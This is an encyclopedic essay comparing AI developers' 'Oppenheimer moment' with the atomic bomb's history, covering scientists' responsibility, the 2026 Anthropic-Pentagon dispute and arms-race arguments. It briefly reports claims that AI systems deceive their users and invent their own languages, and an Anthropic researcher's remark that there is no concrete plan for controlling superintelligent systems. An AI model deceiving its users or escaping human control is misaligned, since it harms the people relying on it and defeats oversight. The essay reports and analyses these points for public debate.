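# The "Oppenheimer moment" comparison between AI researchers and the atomic bomb's builders

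## Where the comparison came from and who has used it

People who say that artificial intelligence (AI) has reached an "Oppenheimer moment" claim that its builders now face a decision, as the atomic bomb's builders once did, either before they succeed or just after. The phrase refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. It became common in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Company heads, investors and a foreign minister have since used it. Some use it to discuss duty, and whether scientists are responsible for what others do with their inventions. Others use it to discuss an arms race, in which each side builds weapons faster because it fears the other's.

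### The bomb and its director

In December 1938 the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch studied puzzling results from a Berlin laboratory and concluded that a uranium nucleus had split in two. Physicists had thought this impossible. They soon saw that splitting one nucleus could cause others to split in a chain reaction, and that this would release far more energy than any conventional explosive. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that such a reaction might soon be possible.

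The Manhattan Project followed. This secret US government programme built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. Oppenheimer ran its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Mecklin (2023) writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many of the leading physicists there had fled Nazi Germany and knew that colleagues who stayed behind were working on a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 16 July the laboratory exploded its first device in the desert, a test called Trinity. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing as many as 200,000 people, according to WNYC's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*.

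After the war, Oppenheimer and other project scientists feared that politicians did not grasp the danger of nuclear technology and argued unsuccessfully for international control of it. Oppenheimer also opposed the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful fusion weapon. In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Dwight Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. After nineteen days of hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission permanently withdrew his security clearance in June 1954, ending his government service. Mecklin attributes the decision chiefly to Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb rather than to any disloyalty. The US energy secretary vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

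People who invoke Oppenheimer seldom say which moment in his life they mean. It could be his decision to join the bomb project, the morning of the test, his campaign for control of atomic weapons, or his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and the consequences he faced for it. In his interview with Mecklin, Nolan called Oppenheimer "the ultimate Rorschach test" and said that anyone who finds simple answers in the story is ignoring part of it.

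### Nolan's report

Nolan has said the film began with a calculation by Los Alamos scientists, who found a very small chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and could not bring that chance to zero. "They went ahead anyway," Nolan told Mecklin. He did not mention AI there, but the episode would understandably interest researchers who think their own work carries some chance of catastrophe.

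Nolan made the remark about AI in New York, on the weekend before the film's release on 21 July 2023. He was on a panel after a preview screening with Kai Bird, co-author of the biography behind the film, Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, and the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne. According to Euronews, Nolan said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this - right now - as their Oppenheimer moment", and that they were looking to "history" to learn what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences. *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*, Weiss's article for SYFY Wire, which had someone in the room, has "his story" instead of "history". Weiss's version is probably right, because Nolan used nearly the same words that August in a *Fresh Air* radio interview carried by WNYC, though there he said "a lot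 of the researchers" instead of "the leading researchers".

Nolan named no researcher on either occasion. He was describing private conversations while promoting his film about Oppenheimer. His statement is evidence that some people in AI talked this way to him, but it does not show how many did or whether any of them meant to act differently as a result.

Nolan's own conclusion was about accountability. On the panel, he predicted that AI would enter defence systems and eventually control nuclear weapons, and he said "we're doomed" if people are allowed to treat AI as separate from whoever programs and uses it. When the moderator, the broadcaster Chuck Todd, asked whether Silicon Valley understood the implications, Nolan replied only that people there say they do, and that this was helpful. He offered Oppenheimer's story as a cautionary tale without easy answers.

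A month earlier, Nolan had expressed a reservation to WIRED magazine that bears on the phrase. The FPS Review's *Christopher Nolan Thinks People Are Going to Blame AI for Everything* quotes him as saying that companies use algorithms, and now AI, "as a means of evading responsibility for their ...". He argued that if people accept that AI is all-powerful, they accept that it can relieve soldiers and executives of blame. He said the greatest danger was that "we attribute these godlike characteristics to it". Slashdot, which carried the same interview on 20 June 2023, also includes a passage in which Nolan compared this to the old habit of making false idols, where people mould something in their own image and then claim godlike powers because they made it.

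Nolan's reservation is hard to reconcile with the slogan he made famous a few weeks later. Anyone who calls the arrival of a chatbot an Oppenheimer moment credits the technology with something like the bomb's power. A company can make the same comparison and sound grave and important without accepting liability for anything in particular. Nolan's two positions are consistent only if the comparison is about the people who wield the technology and leaves open how powerful it is.

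### What people in AI said themselves

Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article on Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, is better evidence than Nolan's recollection because Roose spent time inside the company, one of those that train the most capable AI models. The article was published on 11 July 2023, some days before Nolan's panel. Roose reported that some employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers, weighing moral choices about a technology that could change the course of history. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" and compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff would discuss nothing but food poisoning. The article independently supports Nolan's claim, but only for one company, whose founders had left OpenAI largely over safety, so people elsewhere in the industry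 may not have felt the same way.

Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning history of nearly 900 pages from 1986, also found new readers among AI researchers. Charlie Warzel, writing in *The Atlantic* in July 2023, described it as something close to scripture for those who believe their creations might kill everyone. Rhodes had already appeared that May on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which has a large following in the AI industry. The first topic in the notes to the interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, is the similarity between AI progress and the Manhattan Project, which the notes describe as work on a "potentially apocalyptic technology within an uncertain arms-race situation". In August the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory published *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), whose author had "heard great things"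 about the book. The post also went up on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It opens with two letters, Einstein's to Roosevelt and one from April 1942 in which the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov urged Stalin not to dismiss uranium.

The book's popularity shows that researchers found the parallel interesting, but it doesn't show that they felt bound by it. Rhodes describes a moral catastrophe, but an engineer can also read the book for its account of brilliant people solving an enormous technical problem at great speed.

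### Altman and the Manhattan Project

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has referred to the Manhattan Project repeatedly for more than ten years, mostly as a technical achievement. On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote to Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". He expected to recruit many of the top fifty or so people, and proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. In the email, Altman treated the Manhattan Project as a model for gathering talent quickly to beat a rival, and drew no warning from it.

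Sam Altman made the comparison in a 2019 conversation with Cade Metz of the *New York Times*, who reported it in March 2023. Altman described the Manhattan Project as an effort on the scale to which OpenAI aspired, paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. The writer Jennet Conant takes up the remark about scale in an essay for *Alta*, but for a different purpose. She recalls the Franck Report, in which project scientists looked for an alternative to dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, and then turns to the spring of 2023, when more than 1,000 technology experts and leaders, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

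Altman had hoped Nolan's film "would inspire a generation of kids to be physicists", he wrote on Twitter within days of its release, "but it really missed the mark on that". Musk agreed, according to NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists*. The film they were criticizing was about what success did to the physicists. That September, *New York* magazine profiled Altman under a headline calling him the Oppenheimer of the age.

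Altman's darkest use of the comparison dates from 23 July 2025, in an interview with the comedian Theo Von, This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). Von had asked about reports that AI systems deceive their users and invent their own languages. Altman replied that scientists have at times looked at their creation and asked "what have we done?", and he gave the Manhattan Project scientists watching the Trinity test as the most iconic example. He thought that people working on AI "have that feeling in a very deep way", and added that they expected the result to be great and saw real risks. He then offered "a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb", the transistor, and said that AI would be like it. The transistor was a discovery that spread into every device until nobody noticed it any more.

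Altman compared the mood of AI researchers with the mood at Trinity, but press reports turned this into a statement about GPT-5, the model that OpenAI was about to release. Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* put a sentence in its headline as a quotation, "The Manhattan Project feels very fast, like there are no adults in the room", which Altman did not say. He used "very fast" to describe the last few months in AI. "No adults in the room" comes from a later exchange about data centres, where he recalled starting to suspect, as he grew up, that nobody has a plan for the world. Before either remark, he had said that GPT-5 answered an emailed question he did not quite understand, and that he briefly felt "useless relative to the ai". He did not compare the model with the bomb.

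### The uses others have made of it

Others have used the comparison to argue for particular policies. Within days of the film's release, Alexander Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to armed forces, published an essay urging the United States to build AI weapons. Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" at a conference in Vienna in April 2024 to call for international rules on such weapons. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* argues that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warnings and rushed to deploy a dangerous technology, and that it must not do so again with AI. Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, imagines that a private company had owned the bomb in 1945, and sides with the government against the company. The label was still in use years after the film. RealClearBooks'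 *The Oppenheimer of AI* (June 2026) reviews a book by Sebastian Mallaby, who concludes that competition has overridden commitments to safety in AI.

Karp and Schallenberg differ on whether to go ahead with the weapons. Nolan and Torenberg disagree more than they seem to, since Nolan wants the people who make and use a technology to be held accountable for it, while Torenberg mainly fears that its makers will keep control of it.

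| Who | Date | Role | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan | July 2023 | Director of *Oppenheimer* | Hold people to account for what they do with AI, and do not treat it as a separate agent |
| Alexander Karp | July 2023 | Chief executive of Palantir | The United States should build AI weapons, and engineers should help |
| Alexander Schallenberg | April 2024 | Foreign minister of Austria | States should agree on rules that keep people in control of weapons |
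| Sam Altman | July 2025 | Chief executive of OpenAI | AI will reshape history in ways nobody can foresee, and its builders should carry on |
| Erik Torenberg | March 2026 | Investor at Andreessen Horowitz | The US government, and not the company that built the AI, should decide on its military use |

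## What the builders can do, and who decides how their work is used

The claim about duty rests partly on timing. The physicists built the bomb first and argued about its consequences afterwards, so AI's builders should discuss the consequences of their work now, while they can still change what they are building. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) adds that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and so carry a heavy responsibility.

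The usual evidence on when scientists debate the use of their work is Oppenheimer's testimony at the 1954 hearings on his security clearance. When scientists see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and they argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He said this had been true of the atomic bomb, but he was explaining his record on the hydrogen bomb. In that case he had argued about the consequences beforehand. In October 1949 a committee of scientists he chaired advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and he and five other members warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. The design they knew was clumsy and might never have worked. His opposition faded because Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one early in 1951.

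Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. He told the *New York Times* that when people used to ask how he could work on something so dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. The reporter, Cade Metz, noted that Hinton no longer says this. Hinton gave up the excuse some months after ChatGPT had shown how well the technology worked, which roughly fits the pattern Oppenheimer described, in which scientists argue about what to do with a technology only after it has succeeded.

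The premise about timing is only partly true as history. Leo Szilard worried about atomic bombs from 1933, and scientists in Chicago wrote to Washington about an arms race a month before the Trinity test. But no official had to listen to them. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that President Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy at all. If that is right, arguing early does little good unless the builders have a means of acting on their conclusions. The physicists tried withholding results, advising, petitioning and leaving.

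### Withholding results

Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933. He patented it the next year, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news of fission broke in January 1939, he asked the physicists most likely to see the same possibility to stay quiet. Enrico Fermi, in New York, eventually agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, did not, and his team published two papers in *Nature* that spring. The April paper measured how many neutrons fission releases, which was enough for a competent physicist to infer that a chain reaction was possible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

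Szilard had more success in the United States, where he persuaded Fermi to withhold results showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. In 1940 he also persuaded Louis Turner to delay a paper on the element now called plutonium, which turned out to be a second route to a bomb.

It is doubtful how much this achieved. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusion that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord gives Szilard more credit over graphite. German physicists had measured it wrongly, and without Fermi's figures they came to rely on heavy water, whose supply was vulnerable. But Ord also notes that Soviet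 physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently never noticed. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were building a bomb when well-known names vanished from the journals.

OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar choice in December 2026, after finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research, although the US National Security Agency had asked for one, according to Digg's summary of a *New York Times* report. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026),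 argued for careful disclosure and against slowing such research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Joliot-Curie's refusal supports Goldwasser's point, since Szilard needed only a handful of people to agree and one of them said no. If one company's model can find a weakness, a rival's model will probably find it before long. Still, the companies did roughly what Szilard did, in that they kept working and held back the most dangerous results. A short delay is more useful in their field, because engineers can use a few months' warning to replace a weak cipher, whereas nobody could change the physics of uranium.

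### Advising governments

Oppenheimer had a formal chance to advise on the bomb's use. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, asked its Scientific Panel whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The panel's four members, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

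The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the panel disclaimed political judgement while endorsing a grave political decision, the use of the bomb. Officials could afterwards say that the scientists had looked for an alternative. The panel's less convenient advice, to tell the Soviet Union about the weapon before using it, had less effect. At Potsdam in July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

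Ord thinks that shutting the scientists out of policy was a large mistake, since they had done much of the best thinking about it. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice from them without promising to follow it. Access alone might not have helped. Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and urged them to approach the Soviets. By Ord's account he convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea, and that September the two leaders signed a note calling for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied nuclear diplomacy from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that technical experts may play a critical role but "need to be politically savvy", according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

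The heads of AI companies can easily make themselves heard. In spring 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared before Congress and "pleaded with lawmakers to regulate" the technology his company was developing, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023). Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The linguist Emily Bender replied that such warnings distract people from harms the companies already cause, such as data theft and heavy energy use.

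Whether or not Bender is right about the motive, a company head has more control than the panel had. Oppenheimer and his colleagues owned no share of the bomb, and officials could ignore their advice. Altman was advising Congress on rules for a product his own company sells, and he could have adopted many of those rules at OpenAI that day. Someone with that much control has a duty to do much more than ask for regulation.

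### Petitions and open letters

By 1945 scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished their main work for the project, so they had more time to think about consequences than those at Los Alamos. On 11 June a committee of seven, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, completed the Franck Report. The report predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. It proposed showing the bomb to other nations first, in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later the Scientific Panel advised against relying on a demonstration.

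On 12 July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the weapon.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
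| Hold a public demonstration but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Compton later wrote that 87 per cent of those polled had favoured military use, at least if other means failed. That figure is correct, but 83 per cent had also voted for options that included a demonstration of some kind. The most popular option called for a "military demonstration" without making clear whether that meant bombing a city. Officials who wanted support for their plans could therefore find it in the poll.

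Szilard's petition was clearer. On 17 July, the day after Trinity, he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord blames James Byrnes, the secretary of state, but it is better documented that the petition went through Compton to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who held it until 1 August. Ord says its main effect was that Groves acted against Szilard and fired many of the signers. At the time of the petition, Oppenheimer was advising the government on the bomb's use. Teller later recalled asking him about circulating it at Los Alamos and being told that scientists had no business using their prestige for political ends.

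Staff at AI companies can publish their views. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* puts the number at roughly 1,400. The signers included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Groves could not have suppressed this letter, and the presence of senior people makes retaliation against junior signers less likely. It is a little odd, though, that people who help set the pace at two leading companies asked the government to make slowing down possible. They presumably did so because neither company wanted to slow down alone.

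A petition to an employer can get a more direct answer. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google responded by letting the contract lapse. Palantir and other firms took up the work, so the petition had very little effect on what the Pentagon did.

### Leaving

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the work because he feared a German bomb, and came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. When he learned late that year that the Germans had stopped trying to build one, he asked to go home. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had to agree not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. His departure therefore changed nothing at Los Alamos, but it mattered later,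 when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences. In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat recalled that when he asked others why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. The post passed 150 million views. The Next Web reports that Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years, only four months of them at Anthropic, and that he left two months before his shares would have vested.

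Several colleagues who stayed said he was right. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and according to Lichtenberg he added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. These statements are stronger evidence than the resignation, because Hubinger and Marks still worked for the company they were describing. They don't establish that Hubinger's estimate is correct, and the researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

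Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, disagreed. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him telling a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could limit the harm. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share offering halted while someone investigated the claims. Anthropic went public in November anyway. As of 4 December, none of the major bills in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI had become law, according to the newsletter Transformer.

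Coxon got public attention that Rotblat never had, though perhaps not because of what he said. Lichtenberg points out that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near them, and the public was already angry with the AI industry when Coxon's warning appeared. If timing explains his reach, the next person to resign on principle can't count on the same attention.

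### Who decides on use

Erik Torenberg's essay, mentioned earlier for siding with the government, opens with the film's version of Oppenheimer's visit to the White House after the war. Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, and Truman answers that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg observes that everyone in the story assumes the government will decide. He then imagines that a private, venture-backed company has tested the bomb in 1945 and has two for sale. Truman wants them, hoping to avoid an invasion of Japan. The company's head, also called Oppenheimer, will sell only on conditions. He offers a public demonstration, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas, while the company keeps its own arsenal and the power to turn the switch off. Torenberg grants that the right answer is not obvious and that the US government may not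 always be the best steward. But he thinks anyone who objects to its control must explain why somebody else deserves the power.

He was writing about Anthropic, whose contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and officials then ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days. According to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the word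 "lawful" because US law permits some domestic surveillance. The Pentagon called the company's terms an infringement on the military's authority.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions does not pose the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting.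 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

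Torenberg's story fits the dispute worst in assuming a single supplier. His Truman can take the company's terms or go without the bomb. Hegseth could buy from Anthropic's competitors, and by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude. A company that declines a sale when the government can buy elsewhere still leaves the government to decide how it uses AI. The disarming switch is different, because it would let the seller overrule the buyer during an operation. Much of the disagreement between the appeals judges is about whether Anthropic's restrictions are more like a declined sale or the switch. Torenberg's comparison would be stronger if one company ever pulled far ahead of the rest.

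His solution also mostly moves the problem elsewhere. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Amodei and Altman can't kill multitudes in half an hour, she writes, but each alone decides whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. That harm would come through other people, such as someone who uses a released model to make a biological weapon. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful insofar as it draws attention to this concentration of power. Most Americans are uneasy about the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Handing military AI to the government without conditions would put it under that same president, and company heads would still decide whether to release models to the public, which is the decision that worries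 Gibbons.

### What falls to employees and what to company heads

Oppenheimer is a poor model for a company head because he had too little power. He ran a laboratory for a government that owned everything in it, and he could only advise on the use of the bomb. Amodei or Altman can delay a model, keep it private, write the terms on which an army may use it, or decline the contract. Klare (2025) offers a closer comparison by defining an "Oppenheimer moment" as a choice by senior officials. He dates the original to the summer of 1945, when the leaders at Los Alamos sped up their work after Germany had surrendered. The people at the top control what to build, when to release it and whom to supply, so they have the duties that go with that control. These duties include accepting some outside check, for the reason Gibbons gives.

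Most AI researchers are in a position more like that of the Chicago scientists. They have the same duty to say what they know about the risks, to refuse work they think is wrong and, if nothing else is left, to leave and explain why. They can do all of this more openly than Szilard or Rotblat could, and they have less to lose, since no general can fire them and other employers want them. One engineer's resignation slows a company very little, but a large group can change what the company does. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned as chief executive, and the board gave way within days.

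## The argument from an arms race

Employees who refuse to do the work, alone or in a group, have to answer the old objection that the enemy will do it if they don't. Alexander Karp of Palantir made that objection to Silicon Valley in the *New York Times* on 25 July 2023. In April 2024 Alexander Schallenberg of Austria also spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment", but he asked governments for rules that would restrain everyone.

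### Karp's essay and Schallenberg's speech

In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", Karp (2023) conceded that fears about AI were "not unjustified", and he wanted barriers between AI programs and systems such as electrical grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he thought a halt would be misguided, because "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. He borrowed the game theorist Thomas Schelling's idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and he cited Einstein's letter to Roosevelt as a precedent for acting quickly. He complained that many engineers were willing to write algorithms to place advertisements but not software for the US Marines, and he thought they owed more to the country that had made them rich.

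Karp named no adversary and gave no evidence of what any adversary was building. He was open about Palantir's stake, since armed forces use its software to select targets. His reasoning also overlooks that the open letter he was answering asked for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI, during which an army could have gone on putting existing AI into weapons.

Schallenberg was opening a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024), 144 states attended, and he told them that now was the time to agree on rules "to ensure human control". Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, quotes his warning that the "preventative window" was closing. Karp's essay opens with the Oppenheimer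 of 1942, who took charge of building a weapon before Germany could, but Schallenberg was closer to the Oppenheimer of 1946, who wanted an international body to control it.

### The German bomb

Karp's argument depends on three premises: the rival is building the weapon, the rival will win if we stop, and its victory would be worse than the race. The atomic bomb is the best historical case for the argument, because in 1940 all three looked plausible.

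In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that about a pound of separated uranium would make a bomb that no shelter could withstand. They had no information that anyone else had thought of such a bomb. They considered it quite possible that nobody in Germany had, but also "quite conceivable" that Germany was already working on one. They urged Britain to start at once, because the only effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another, and separating the uranium would take months at best. They proposed the bomb as a deterrent and doubted that Britain could use it at all, because windborne radioactivity would kill large numbers of civilians.

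The Bodleian Library's catalogue entry, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, credits the memorandum with helping to set up both the British and the American projects. Roosevelt's first uranium committee, meanwhile, "did virtually nothing" for two years, the historian James Hershberg says in *James Hershberg's Interview*.

Frisch and Peierls also suggested how to check whether Germany was working on a bomb. Britain could watch the Czech uranium mines, look for German purchases of uranium abroad, and find out where the chemist Klaus Clusius was, since he had invented the best method of separating isotopes. Their calculations made a secret German bomb look easier to build than it was. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, more than a hundred times their estimate. They thought a separation plant might be too small to attract attention, but one of the American plants, at Oak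 Ridge in Tennessee, was half a mile long.

By the summer of 1942 German officials had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues kept working on a reactor, but it never sustained a chain reaction. The Allies had no good evidence of this until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission, Alsos, found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. He later recalled telling an army officer it was good that the Americans would not need to use theirs, to which the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

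Rotblat went home, but the project continued for other reasons. General Groves told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge, in September 1942, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Einstein, whose letter Karp holds up as a model, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Fear of Germany was a good reason to start in 1940, but by 1945 it was a poor reason to continue. Karp does not say what evidence would make him stop, though anyone who justifies a project by a rival's progress ought to say so in advance.

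Stopping also probably would not have let a rival win. Germany was far from building a bomb. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually, but the American project helped it do so sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

China now has the role in the argument that Germany had for the atomic bomb's builders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, an American race could provoke the Chinese programme that people cite to justify it. They also note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, as it did in the 1940s.

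Few people would dispute that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been worse than an arms race. But Arthur Compton of the Scientific Panel said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind by igniting the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a 1959 article, reported that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Evan Hubinger puts the risk from AI at more than one in ten, and at those odds someone who shared Compton's priorities would have to accept defeat.

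### Binding rules in Geneva and the Baruch Plan

Most states at the Vienna conference wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, Britain, Japan and several others preferred to keep talking within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The conference's architect, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, also had doubts. Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*, quotes him as saying that a classical approach to arms control "doesn't work" here, because the subject is a combination of civilian and military technologies rather than a single weapon.

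Support for rules remained broad. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, as Magnus Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Halfway through the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

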